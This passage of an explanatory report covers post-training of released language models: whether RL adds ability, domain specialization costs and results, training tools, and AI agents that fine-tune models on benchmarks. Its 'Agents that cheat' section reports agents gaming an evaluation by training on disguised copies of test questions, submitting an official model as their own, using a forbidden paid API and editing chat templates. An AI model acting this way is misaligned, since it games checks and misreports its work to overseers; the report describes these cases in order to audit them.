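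They also count 538 problems that the starting models couldn't solve in 256 attempts, 226 of which became solvable. But for three of the five models, these counts don't match the published scores, so the averages are safer to use. The starting scores are also strangely low. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got 15.2% on MATH500 with one attempt, whereas the 14-billion-parameter version that Confucius3-Math was built on scores 93.9%. The test setup may have cut off or misread many answers, and some of the improvement could come from the models learning to answer in a form the test accepted. Even if the reported improvement is taken at face value, it came from combining RL with a teacher, and the comparison with ordinary RL agrees with Yue's finding.

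Composer 2 is the best evidence on the other side. Cursor reports that both the average score and the best of several attempts improved throughout RL. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, takes this as a sign that the model was learning "new solution paths rather than just concentrating on known ones". The central method used no teacher's solutions, and the tasks required many steps in a realistic environment, one of the conditions that Yue's team thought might make a difference. But the RL-trained models that Yue's team tested also beat their starting models when given few attempts, so the Composer result contradicts the team's finding only if it holds for hundreds of attempts.

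A test that settled the question would compare the same model before and after RL, with no training on a teacher's solutions in between. It would use problems written after both models were finished, check answers strictly enough to rule out lucky guesses, and give each model thousands of attempts at each problem. If the trained model solved problems that the starting model kept missing even as the number of attempts grew, RL would have added ability. If the starting model eventually solved all the same problems, RL would only have made the model more reliable.

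Such a test can prove only a limited amount, because a language model has at least a tiny chance of writing almost any text. If its chance of solving a problem is one in a million, even 10,000 attempts would have only a 1% chance of producing a solution. RL that raised the chance per attempt to 50% would be as useful as a new ability, whether or not it counts as one. If the starting chance is 2%, about 35 attempts give the model an even chance of success. Someone with few problems to solve and a program that can check the answers could then run the extra attempts instead of training the model.

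## Domain specialization: continued pretraining or supervised fine-tuning

Extra attempts can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a company's internal rules or the text of a new regulation. People who want a model for medicine, law or another field therefore usually train it. SFT can teach a model one narrow job, such as labeling a hospital's scan reports, for a few dollars in computing. Teaching it a whole field usually takes continued pretraining on billions of tokens, and the gains are often small.

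### Doing one narrow task well

Radiologists describe brain scans in free text, which hospitals can't easily count or search. Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, trained Google's Gemma-3-12B to read reports of bleeding in the brain and classify the bleeding as acute, subacute, chronic or a mixture of old and new. Labeling 2,000 real reports with GPT-4o cost $4.88. Training an adapter on them took 1 hour and 39 minutes on one Nvidia L40S, a cheaper processor than the H100, and cost $1.17. Labeling and training together cost about $6, while computing for all 20 of the study's training runs cost $67.

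The team scored the models with F1, which combines precision P (the share of the model's labels that are right) with recall R (the share of true labels that it finds):

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The table gives the average over the four labels on 100 test reports.

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, no further training | 0.667 |
| Gemma-3-12B, 2,000 reports written by GPT-4o | 0.645 |
| Gemma-3-12B, 2,000 real reports labeled by GPT-4o | 0.845 |
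| GPT-4o | 0.850 |

Generating the invented reports cost $33, far more than labeling real ones. Mansuri and colleagues say that no model trained on the invented reports beat the untrained Gemma at any size of training set. One run that trained on 1,000 of them with a different method did reach 0.735, but the same method reached only 0.635 with 2,000, so the higher score may have been luck.

The $1.17 assumes that the hospital owns its processor and keeps it busy, at about $0.71 an hour. Even at the H100 rental rate of $2.74 an hour, the run would cost under $5. A bigger limitation is that the small model only matched GPT-4o, which is far from the best model of 2026, and reproduced its teacher's weaknesses. Both models scored below 0.5 on chronic bleeding, although the test set had only six such cases.

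The project also needed an archive of real reports and 200 reports that doctors had labeled by hand. Three radiologists read each of the 100 test reports, while a trainee labeled each of the other 100 and a senior doctor checked the labels. Assuming each of these 500 readings took two minutes and the readers' time cost $150 an hour, the readings would cost $2,500, about 400 times as much as building the model.

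Airbnb, the home-rental company, needed many more examples to train a classifier for a subtler task, checking content before publication for violations of its pricing and payment rules. In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Gibson and Elmalaha report that fine-tuning Gemma4-E2B, which has 2 billion effective parameters, on hundreds of thousands of examples raised its F1 from 0.563 to 0.902. With the same 400-word prompt, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.96, for an F1 of 0.88. A 2,700-word prompt with worked examples added one to three points to the proprietary models' scores, which brought the best of them roughly level with the fine-tuned Gemma model.

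The comparison slightly favors the small model, which returns a score, because the engineers reported its F1 at the cutoff that worked best on the test set. GPT-6.1 Sol answers only yes or no, so it has no cutoff to adjust. With 10,000 test examples, this advantage shouldn't matter much.

Speed and running costs were the stronger reasons to train. Airbnb needed an answer within 200 milliseconds. The small model typically took 35 milliseconds and GPT-6.1 Sol about 900. At thousands of requests a minute, the frontier models also cost about 100 times as much as renting one processor, though they were cheaper below roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute.

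If Airbnb's training set held 300,000 examples of 700 tokens each, one pass through it would take an H100 less than two hours and cost about $5. An outsider could easily pay for that but wouldn't have the examples, which came from Airbnb's own users.

### How continued pretraining works

A model specialized for a field has to answer questions nobody anticipated, so training it on examples of one task isn't enough. Continued pretraining uses raw text from the field instead, and most of the work is choosing that text.

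*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco, a maker of network equipment, did this for computer security. Cisco's crawler collected over 4 tebibytes of raw web data. A search for about 800 security terms let through too many irrelevant pages, so the team had a Gemini model label 26,000 documents and trained a small classifier on the labels. Filtering and removing duplicates left 25 gibibytes of text, or 5.1 billion tokens. The team avoided ready-made web collections because their filters tend to throw out descriptions of software flaws, which are so full of code and abbreviations that they don't look like English.

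Developers usually mix in general text to limit forgetting, a practice called replay, but they don't agree on how much. In *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B*, Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024) trained two legal models on data that included about 2% general text and 5% mathematics, which they added because an earlier version had reasoned poorly. In *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a Chinese legal model on 80% general text and 20% legal text.

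After this training, a model may no longer behave like an assistant, and one built from a base model may never have done so. One remedy is to post-train the model afterward. Colombo and colleagues used about a million general instructions, added synthetic conversations about legal documents, and finished with preference optimization. They still found their models slightly weaker than the standard versions at following general instructions, and said the original developers' post-training was hard to match. Wu, Liu and colleagues used 100,000 instructions, 30% of them legal.

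A less demanding remedy is to continue pretraining a finished assistant and then blend the new weights with the old ones, as Thomson's developers did. This method needs no new instruction data. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to eight Qwen assistants of up to 8 billion parameters, using German medical text.

The table compares the three projects on security and law. The estimates for the first two use the 6PD formula and cover a single pass through the text.

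| Project | Starting model | Text | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's security model | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 billion tokens | about 170 H100-hours, $470 (estimate) |
| LuWen | Baichuan 7B | 200 gigabytes, perhaps 50 billion tokens | about 1,500 H100-hours, $4,000 (estimate) |
| SaulLM, both models | Mixtral 54B and 141B | over 540 billion legal tokens | over 160,000 hours on AMD MI250s, equal to about 60,000 H100-hours or $165,000 |

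SaulLM's compute total looks too small for 540 billion tokens of text, even though it also includes debugging and post-training. One full pass of both models through that text would have taken about 340,000 MI250-hours at the 40% utilization that Colombo and colleagues report. The 540 billion is therefore probably the size of the collection, not the amount the models trained on.

Colombo and colleagues tested what this stage added by giving the same post-training to the original Mixtral 54B. The version with continued pretraining did about 7% better on a set of legal reasoning tests, with gains in all five categories. Cisco's gains were less even:

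| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Cisco's model | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the root cause of a software flaw | 63.0 | 72.0 | 70.9 |
| Threat intelligence questions | 62.3 | 66.2 | 67.8 |
| General security questions (CyberMetric) | 84.8 | 84.8 | 91.8 |
| General security questions (SecBench) | 73.5 | 72.3 | 83.2 |

The model also lost 2.4 points on the general-knowledge exam MMLU. It beat a model nine times its size on one specialized task, but training on 5 billion tokens about security did not raise its score on broad security exams. The larger general model scored much higher on those. Much of the model's later progress came from post-training. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes an assistant version, and *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a reasoning version that beat the assistant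 on eight of ten security tests, by up to 13 points.

LuWen's results are harder to interpret. On questions about which law applies, human graders gave it 84 points out of 100, against 44 for a Baichuan model that had only SFT. Wu, Liu and colleagues credit continued pretraining for the difference. But LuWen also has a statute lookup system, which could explain much of the difference if it was on during the test.

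Doll and colleagues tested 18 checkpoints of each model to track how it changed during training. An AI judge compared the checkpoints' written answers with the original model's, and multiple-choice exams measured medical knowledge. In the typical model, the judge's ratings reached 90% of their total gain after 1.7 billion tokens, and exam scores did so after 3.5 billion. Helpfulness, clarity and engagement stopped improving early, but factual accuracy kept rising to the end. With only six models to compare, the difference in speed between ratings and exam scores falls just short of statistical significance, but it matches the pattern in the ChatGPT imitations of 2023. Someone who stopped training when the answers began to sound medical would have missed much of the knowledge.

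### Why SFT is a poor way to add facts

It would be much cheaper to write the missing facts as questions and answers and run SFT on those. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family. To find out which facts the model already knew, they first collected 170 answers to each question, using ten different prompts. If none was right, they counted the fact as unknown.

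They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones much more slowly. Accuracy on new test questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. As it went on to memorize the rest, accuracy fell. A simple formula fits the results well:

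Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned so far, and U is the same share for unknown examples. If half the set is unknown and the model has learned only the known half, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6%, which falls to 36.4% once the model has learned the unknown half too.

The test questions covered other facts, so the model was getting worse at recalling facts it had already learned. The decline was greatest when every training example contained a fact new to the model. On questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly, accuracy was 95.6% at the best stopping point but 55.8% after 50 passes. Gekhman and colleagues treat such errors as hallucinations, meaning confident false statements. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a possible reason: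 after learning a new fact, a model becomes more likely to give that fact's answer even where it is irrelevant.

Stopping training early or removing the unknown examples prevents most of the harm, but neither helps someone whose aim is to teach the model the unknown facts.

The experiment doesn't rule out adding new facts to a model's weights after pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues taught a model some recent news through SFT, though it still made up details. Gekhman's training set stated each fact in one short question and answer, which the model saw up to 50 times, whereas pretraining usually presents a well-known fact in many different contexts. Presenting each fact in more varied text might therefore work better than repeating it more often.

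### Making a small collection larger

*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) tested continued pretraining on 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. Training Llama 3 8B on the original text made it slightly worse at answering multiple-choice questions about those texts. The team then had GPT-4 Turbo list the people, places and ideas in each text and write about how pairs and groups of three were related. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times the original amount.

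| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no access to the texts | 39.5% |
| After training on 455 million synthetic tokens | 56.2% |
| No training, but retrieval of relevant passages | 60.4% |
| Both | 62.6% |

In retrieval, software searches a collection for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. Retrieval did better than training and was much less work. The setting suited retrieval, because each question named its article and the search found the right one 99.6% of the time. Training still added two points on top of retrieval.

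Training on the synthetic text twice would take about 31 H100-hours and cost $84, not counting the general text that the team mixed in. Generating the 455 million tokens of synthetic text would cost about $4,600, not counting the long prompts, at the $10 per million output tokens that Mansuri and colleagues give for GPT-4o in 2026.

Up to 455 million tokens, each tenfold increase in synthetic text added roughly the same number of points. Yang and colleagues explain the curve by treating knowledge as a network of relations between things. The source states some relations directly, and others follow from combining them. After t synthetic texts, the share of relations the model knows is about

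A(t) = p + C × [1 − Σₖ μₖ (1 − aₖ)ᵗ]

Here p is the share that the source states and C is the further share that follows from it. The relations in group k make up a fraction μₖ of that further share, and each new text has a chance aₖ of supplying any one of them. A hundred texts supply 63% of the group if that chance is 1%, but under 10% if it is 0.1%. The model therefore learns the easy relations first, then improves more and more slowly. It can't learn more than the source states or implies, however much text the modifier generates.

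Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, had a model propose ways to study each document, such as a timeline for a piece of history or a quiz for a list of names, and then write the material. They compared this with simpler methods by training Llama 3.1 8B on about 4 billion words from each method.

| Training text | Obscure facts from Wikipedia | Questions on company filings |
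|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 17.6 |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading | 63.3 | 26.8 |
| No training, right document in the prompt | 65.9 | 44.4 |

When the team also told the model what kind of test to prepare for, the Wikipedia score reached 66.3, as good as having the article in the prompt. Many questions about company filings require calculation or reasoning as well as recall, and having the document in the prompt worked much better for the filings than relying on recall.

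The Wikipedia documents were about 6,000 articles, or roughly 0.1% of the encyclopedia, so the model trained on roughly 650,000 words for each. Adding 16 times as many articles to the training set sharply reduced the model's recall of the original ones. Lin, Berges and colleagues restored it by raising the learning rate 30-fold and mixing in far more general text, which made the training much more like pretraining. In the largest of these runs, the articles covered by the test made up 2.5% of the data.

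They then generated a trillion tokens from 6 million Wikipedia articles. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model beat Llama 3.1 405B on factual questions. By the 6PD formula, one pass through a trillion tokens takes about 34,000 H100-hours and costs $92,000, excluding the general text and the cost of writing the material. These results are good evidence that further training can add facts to a released model, but at a cost much closer to that of pretraining than of SFT.

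### Medical models that didn't beat their own base models

Medicine has attracted more of these projects than most fields. Meditron, one of the best known, used a training set of 48.1 billion tokens of medical articles and guidelines (*MedLLM*, 2026). Training the 70-billion-parameter version on that set once would take about 14,000 H100-hours and cost about $39,000.

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) questioned whether such projects had achieved much. Developers had often compared a medical model with unrelated models, or used a prompt that suited their own model best. Jeong and colleagues compared each of ten medical models with the general model it was adapted from. They chose the best prompt for each model separately and counted one model as better only if the difference was statistically significant.

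On questions about real clinical notes, the medical models won 26.7% of comparisons, tied 16.7% and lost 56.7% when the prompt included three worked examples. Fine-tuning both models in each pair on the task gave the medical models an average advantage of 1.6 points on exam-style questions, but none on clinical notes. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), the team's shorter first paper, reports that OpenBioLLM-70B won 30.8% of its comparisons and lost none, while the small version of Meditron lost 76.9%.

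The general models may already have trained on much of the same medical literature. Journal articles also differ greatly from the hurried, abbreviated notes that doctors write. Some of the ten models had trained mostly on exam questions and conversations, so the study is not purely a test of continued pretraining. It also covers models from 2023 and 2024. A poor training recipe could explain some of the losses.

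Later work supports a more limited case for specialization. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) finds that two newer medical models, MedGemma-4B and BioMed-R1-8B, scored about 17% and 20% higher than their base models. But Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical training beyond what Alibaba had given it, had the best average in the same comparison. *MedMeta* (2026) compared MedGemma with Gemma on drawing conclusions from medical studies. AI judges rated MedGemma higher when the models worked from memory, but its advantage disappeared when both received the relevant studies.

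Doll and colleagues also compared each model with its own starting point and found uneven gains. The AI judge preferred the answers of all eight models to those of the originals, but only two of the eight scored higher than their originals on a test that used scoring criteria written by physicians.

Better base models seem to make specialization harder as well as less necessary. *Baichuan-M1* (2025) reports that the developers of a Chinese medical model found in early experiments that they could hardly improve a well-trained base model's medical skills without damaging its general ones, so they trained a new model from scratch. Training from scratch takes far more resources than most people who modify released models have.

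### Choosing a method

The case for training is strongest when pretraining can't have covered the material. C3 AI, a business-software company, has its own system for describing data, which doesn't appear in public text. According to *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026), C3 AI reported that models with retrieval alone passed 11% of its internal coding test. Agents and tools raised frontier models to around 60%, but each answer then took about two minutes. The company fine-tunes its own model for this work, but these figures don't measure how much the training added.

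Lorica recommends retrieval for information that changes or is too large to put into the weights, post-training for changing behavior, and continued pretraining for knowledge that public data barely covers. A simple test can help tell these cases apart. The modifier takes questions the model gets wrong, puts the right document in the prompt and asks again. If the answers are now correct, the model only lacked the information, and retrieval can supply it. If the model draws the right information from the document but answers in the wrong form or applies the wrong standard, a few thousand examples will probably fix that. Continued pretraining makes sense when the model can't use the document because it lacks background knowledge of the field, or when retrieval takes too long.

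| Need | Method | Computing for one training run | Other main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that change or need a source | Retrieval | none | longer prompts, about 1 cent per question for 4,000 extra tokens at GPT-4o's price |
| One narrow, stable task | SFT | $1 to $10 | real examples and expert checks, often thousands of dollars |
| A small, fixed set of documents | Continued pretraining on synthetic text | about $100 | about $5,000 to generate the text |
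| A whole field | Continued pretraining, then post-training | about $500 to $180,000 | collecting text, trial runs and testing |

The 200-billion-token stage of Thomson's training is the top of the range. Whether a specialized model recovers its cost also depends on how much it is used. Mansuri and colleagues calculate that their $6 model pays for itself at about 900 reports a year, but that figure leaves out the radiologists' time. If that time is assumed to cost $2,500, the hospital would need to process more than a million reports to recover the cost at a saving of about a fifth of a cent per report, unless it also values privacy or a model that doesn't change without notice.

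Anyone who specializes a model will probably also have to repeat the training to keep up with newer models. C3 AI has trained five generations of its model as stronger open models have appeared. Each time, it could reuse its documents and tests but had to run the training again.

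## Skills and tools needed outside large laboratories

C3 AI could repeat its training because its staff knew how to do it. Someone without that expertise could afford a $5 run but might be unable to set it up.

The skill barrier to ordinary supervised fine-tuning is now low. Free software handles most of the routine work, and AI agents can carry out a whole run on their own. Choosing good data, designing rewards for reinforcement learning and telling whether a model has improved are still hard for both agents and people.

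### From choosing a model to running it

The first step is to pick a starting model. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models and quotes an analyst who considers the site the practical route for most companies to test, fine-tune and deploy one. A poor choice can make later training much less effective. LIMO's 817 training examples, for instance, worked far better on Qwen2.5 than on the older Qwen1.5. Public rankings can narrow the list, but companies also test candidates on their own work. According to Lorica, Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 after testing several models on coding knowledge and on its own code.

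Next, the examples need the right format. A chat model receives a conversation as one continuous text, with special markers that show where each turn begins and ends. This layout is called the chat template, and it differs between model families. If the software that later runs the model uses a different template from the training examples, the model gets prompts unlike those it was trained on, and its answers get worse.

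The marker that ends an answer causes particular trouble. A base model has had little training in producing it, so it may answer a question and then keep writing. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* that even leading AI agents mishandled this marker. Some trained adapters several times on very small datasets without changing the setting for the end marker, and the resulting models couldn't stop properly. Training libraries usually apply the right template automatically if the developer supplied one with the weights. Many base models come without one, so the modifier has to choose a template.

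The modifier then sets the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. A learning rate that is too high damages the model, and one that is too low barely changes it. Too many passes make the model memorize the examples. Nobody can calculate the best values in advance, so experts try several. Thomson's developers compared four learning rates, and the TinyLoRA team tried seven. A beginner can start with the settings from a published recipe for a similar model and vary them. When a run costs a few dollars, trial and error can replace much of the experience, provided the beginner can tell which run worked best.

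Forgetting is easy to miss because the training loss can keep falling while the model gets worse at tasks the training data doesn't cover. Lorica reports that Thomson Reuters started with fairly simple adapter training, which improved the targeted tasks but weakened other abilities. Software can apply the usual remedies, such as mixing in general examples or averaging the new weights with the old ones, but someone first has to notice that the model has lost abilities.

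To see what a change did, the modifier has to compare the new model with the original on questions that neither has trained on, using the same prompts and settings. The RLHF Book lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* says that developers base every training decision on benchmark numbers, and discusses three reasons to distrust them: random variation, test questions that leak into training data, and gaming. Random variation alone can mislead a beginner. On 100 questions, a score of 60% has a margin of error of almost 10 points in either direction, so the better of two similar runs may have scored higher by chance.

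Finally, the modifier needs software that loads the finished weights and answers requests. Most problems at this stage are mundane, such as a missing configuration file. Renting one H100 around the clock at $2.74 an hour costs about $2,000 a month, far more than most of the small training runs described so far, but a model with a few billion parameters can run on a good home computer.

### Libraries and hosted services

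Unsloth, Axolotl and LLaMA-Factory are free, open-source libraries that combine most of these steps. The user supplies examples and settings, and the library loads the model, applies the chat template, adds an adapter, runs the training and saves the result. Axolotl reads its settings from a text file, and LLaMA-Factory also has a web page with menus for choosing them. Unsloth can run models as well as train them. With any of the three, the user still has to find a processor with enough memory and get the software working on it.

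Hosted services manage the hardware for the customer. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* describes a service in which the customer writes the training loop, the code that decides what happens at each step, and the company runs it on its own processors. The service supports SFT and RL on models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi. Kimi K2.5, the model Cursor built on, has over a trillion parameters, and managing the hardware for a model that size is a specialist job. Together also sells an older, simpler product for SFT and DPO that runs the job for the customer. Thinking Machines' Tinker resembles Together's newer service. The customer's code runs on an ordinary computer and sends instructions to Thinking Machines' processors, which hold the model and train an adapter.

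Amazon Nova Forge offers companies partly trained versions of Amazon's Nova models and managed training infrastructure. Lorica says Reddit used it to build a moderation model. A CNBC story he links to gives the price as $100,000 a year in December 2025. The same money would rent four H100s around the clock for a year, so the service makes little sense for a small job. Nova is also a closed model, so this route doesn't involve released weights.

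### One-person projects

One person can do all of these steps. The model card for *brie llama 3b* describes an adapter of about 19 megabytes that teaches Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to write contemplative prose and cultural criticism. Its creator wrote all 1,213 training examples. Two passes through them took about 36 minutes on one rented Nvidia A40, an older and slower processor than the H100. Even at the H100's hourly rate, 36 minutes would cost $1.64. If each example took ten minutes to write, the writing took about 200 hours.

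The creator also had four AI judges from three labs compare the adapted model with the original in 57 blind trials, with the answers in random order. But 57 trials can reveal only a large difference, since a model no better than the original would win anywhere from 37% to 63% of them by chance. Using four judges helps less than it seems to, because they all read the same answers and may share tastes.

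OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b only in post-trained form. In 2025, Jack Morris trained an adapter that made it write like a base model, continuing a text instead of replying to it. One researcher could thus reverse the most visible effect of a large company's post-training without access to the company's base model.

These examples can't show how hard the work is for a beginner. People publish the models that turned out well, and nobody counts the people who gave up because their model produced nonsense.

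### AI agents that do the training

Handing the entire job to an AI agent is a better test of whether skill matters, because anyone can ask an agent to do it. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a base model, a test on which to improve its score, a single H100 with internet access and ten hours. They provided no training data, starter code or settings. Each agent faced 28 tasks, one for each pairing of four base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) with seven tests. The rules forbade training on the test questions, changing the test software or submitting a different model. An AI judge checked for violations, and a run that broke the rules received the base model's score.

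In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma 3 4B on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The base model solved none of 20 sample problems. Claude found public coding data, wrote a filter to remove anything that resembled the test, and started training on 203,178 examples. The run timed out after 5 hours and 43 minutes, with training 38% complete. An experienced engineer would have timed the first few steps before committing more than half the available time to one run. With about four hours left, Claude cut the set to 20,000 examples. The new model then failed to load because a configuration file was missing, so Claude copied the file from the original model. The trained model scored 28.7%, and a final run on up to 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The job took 9 hours and 20 minutes, and using Claude cost $4.62.

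The overall score is an average in which each test has a weight proportional to

wᵢ = 1 / (oᵢ − bᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the base models' average score on test i, and oᵢ is the average for the versions that the developers post-trained. The formula gives more weight to tests on which official post-training raised scores less. With these weights, an agent's gain in the weighted average, divided by the official versions' gain, equals the share of the gap between base and official scores that the agent closed, averaged across the seven tests.

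The table compares the best agent in the March 2026 paper with two later results from *TrainExplorer* (2026). *TrainExplorer* presents a system of several cooperating agents, which used the open model GLM-5.2 for these results.

| Test | Base models | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Official versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
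| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Calling software functions (BFCL) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

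Claude Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the gap between the base models and the official versions, GPT-5.6 Sol closed 66%, and TrainExplorer closed 72%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had closed about 5%. The comparison in *TrainExplorer* doesn't include newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol, so current agents may do better.

Part of the gain is easy to get because base models often fail these tests by answering in the wrong format. With a few worked examples in the prompt and no training, base models scored 18.1, 5 points below the models Opus 4.6 trained. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought approaching 50 would probably require distillation from a stronger model, RL or new methods. The two later results are already above the level they expected to be easy, but the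 scores for competition math and creative writing remain far below the official ones.

Comparing agents with the official versions is an imperfect way to measure skill. The official versions' developers used thousands of GPU-hours and wanted models that were good at many things, whereas an agent had ten hours to improve a model on one test. This narrower goal is why agents could beat the official versions at calling functions. No human engineers worked under the same limits, so the results also can't show whether an agent matches a skilled person.

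Someone who wants to modify a small model can buy a competent attempt, a day's work by an AI agent, for under $60. Rank and colleagues put the processor cost at up to $30 per task. Charges for Opus 4.6 came to $600 to $750, apparently for all 28 tasks, which adds $21 to $27 per task.

### What better agents do differently

*TrainExplorer* describes a system meant to give AI agents some habits of a good researcher. Agents tend to pick a familiar method and then adjust only its details. They also change several things at once, so they can't tell which change helped. In TrainExplorer, a planning agent chooses possible methods from a library of more than 300 research papers. Other agents then run experiments that each change one part of the process, and compare the result with the previous version. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7 in Claude Code, a general coding agent, and 39.0 in TrainExplorer, where it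 switched strategies about four times as often.

In tests on the smallest base model, removing the planning step lowered the score from 37.8 to 32.5, and removing the one-change rule lowered it to 34.2. Knowing the literature and running clean experiments therefore each add several points, and software can provide much of both.

Gao and colleagues trained a released model to do post-training itself. They recorded frontier models working on 281 post-training tasks and kept 324 sessions after removing those that showed bad habits or no improvement. Fine-tuning Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on these sessions raised its PostTrainBench score from 13.1 to 30.0. Under the same conditions, GPT-5.5 scored 27.8 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.4. The model didn't work entirely alone, since it had written guidance from human experts and datasets downloaded in advance. Still, a few hundred demonstrations made an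 open model about as good at post-training as GPT-5.5, a closed model from earlier in the year.

### Agents that cheat

An agent that reports a high score hasn't necessarily improved the model. When Rank and colleagues audited their newer runs, the AI judge flagged contamination 23 times, meaning that test material was in the training data. Opus 4.6, the best agent overall, received 12 of those flags in 84 runs. In one case, it copied test problems and added "_custom" to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. MiniMax M2.5 trained its model on the whole science test, repeated ten times. After its own attempts produced garbage, Kimi K2.5 submitted Alibaba's official version of Qwen3-1.7B as its work.

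GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that the rules forbade using OpenAI's paid interface to generate training data. About four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts, it did so anyway, probably because the rule was no longer in the text it could see. The *PostTrainBench* changelog also records that the organizers had to repeat runs for five agents because agents had edited the chat template, which can change a score without any training.

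It is sometimes hard to say what counts as contamination. Opus 4.6 studied which function-calling questions its model got wrong and generated training data to target those faults, and the audit counted this as contamination. Yet Gao and colleagues instruct agents to study failures and choose data accordingly, and they list not doing so among the worst habits of current agents. The practice is sound when the failed questions come from a separate practice set, but it makes the final score misleading when that score is based on the same questions.

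Rank and colleagues caught these cases because they had a judge that read the code and a test the agent didn't control. Someone who asks an agent to fine-tune a model at home would have to set up both. For the test, they would have to write or set aside their own questions, keep them away from the agent and run the comparison themselves.

### Choosing data and designing rewards

Agents do much worse when the goal is broader. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could improve a model in math, code, finance, medicine and science at once. Over five rounds, each agent picked data from Hugging Face, trained an adapter on up to 15 million tokens and saw the results on practice tests. The table shows the average change in scores on questions the agents never saw, using each agent's best round on the practice tests.

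| Agent | Average change in points |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | +2.3 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.6 |
| CheetahClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, which closed two-thirds of the gap on PostTrainBench, barely improved these models. The models' starting point probably explains much of the difference. Qwen3-4B already answered 65% of the math questions correctly here, so the agent had less to gain from fixing the format. The largest improvement, 15 points in medicine, was in a base model that often failed to end its answers.

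Math scores fell in particular. By the last round, the average was lower for all nine combinations of agent and base model, though in one case by only 0.2 points. This happened even though the agents saw results on similar math problems after every round. In seven of the nine combinations, the best round on the practice tests came before the last one, so a modifier who kept the final model would usually have kept a worse one.

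The agents also disagreed about which data to use. Wang and colleagues measured the overlap between two selections A and B as the number of datasets in both, divided by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap in the datasets chosen averaged 0.24 between two runs of the same agent and 0.07 between different agents. If two agents each picked 20 datasets, an overlap of 0.07 would mean they had fewer than three in common. If there were a well-understood way to choose training data, the agents would probably agree more often.

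Post-training uses tasks, which for reinforcement learning means a problem, a setting to work in and a way to score the result. These are scarcer than text. *There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026) argues that pretraining was possible because people had already put an enormous amount of writing online for other reasons. No comparable public stock of tasks exists, and creating one takes a lot of work, as Gao and colleagues found. Their software searched three years of papers from leading conferences, along with an existing testing platform, and found 547 candidates. Only 315 could be made to run, and 281 remained after the team removed tasks that had unreliable scoring or on which weak and strong models performed too similarly.

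Those tasks at least came with a scoring method. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026), which describes RL on the open model GLM-5.3 Flash for office work, argues that a simple program can't check most professional work. The quality of a memo depends on judgment and taste, so someone has to design the reward for each task. Thomson's developers had the same difficulty when an AI judge's overall grades barely tracked those of legal experts. The agents in PostTrainBench mostly avoided the problem because they all relied on SFT. Only the Claude agents tried RL, with rewards that checked for the right answer.

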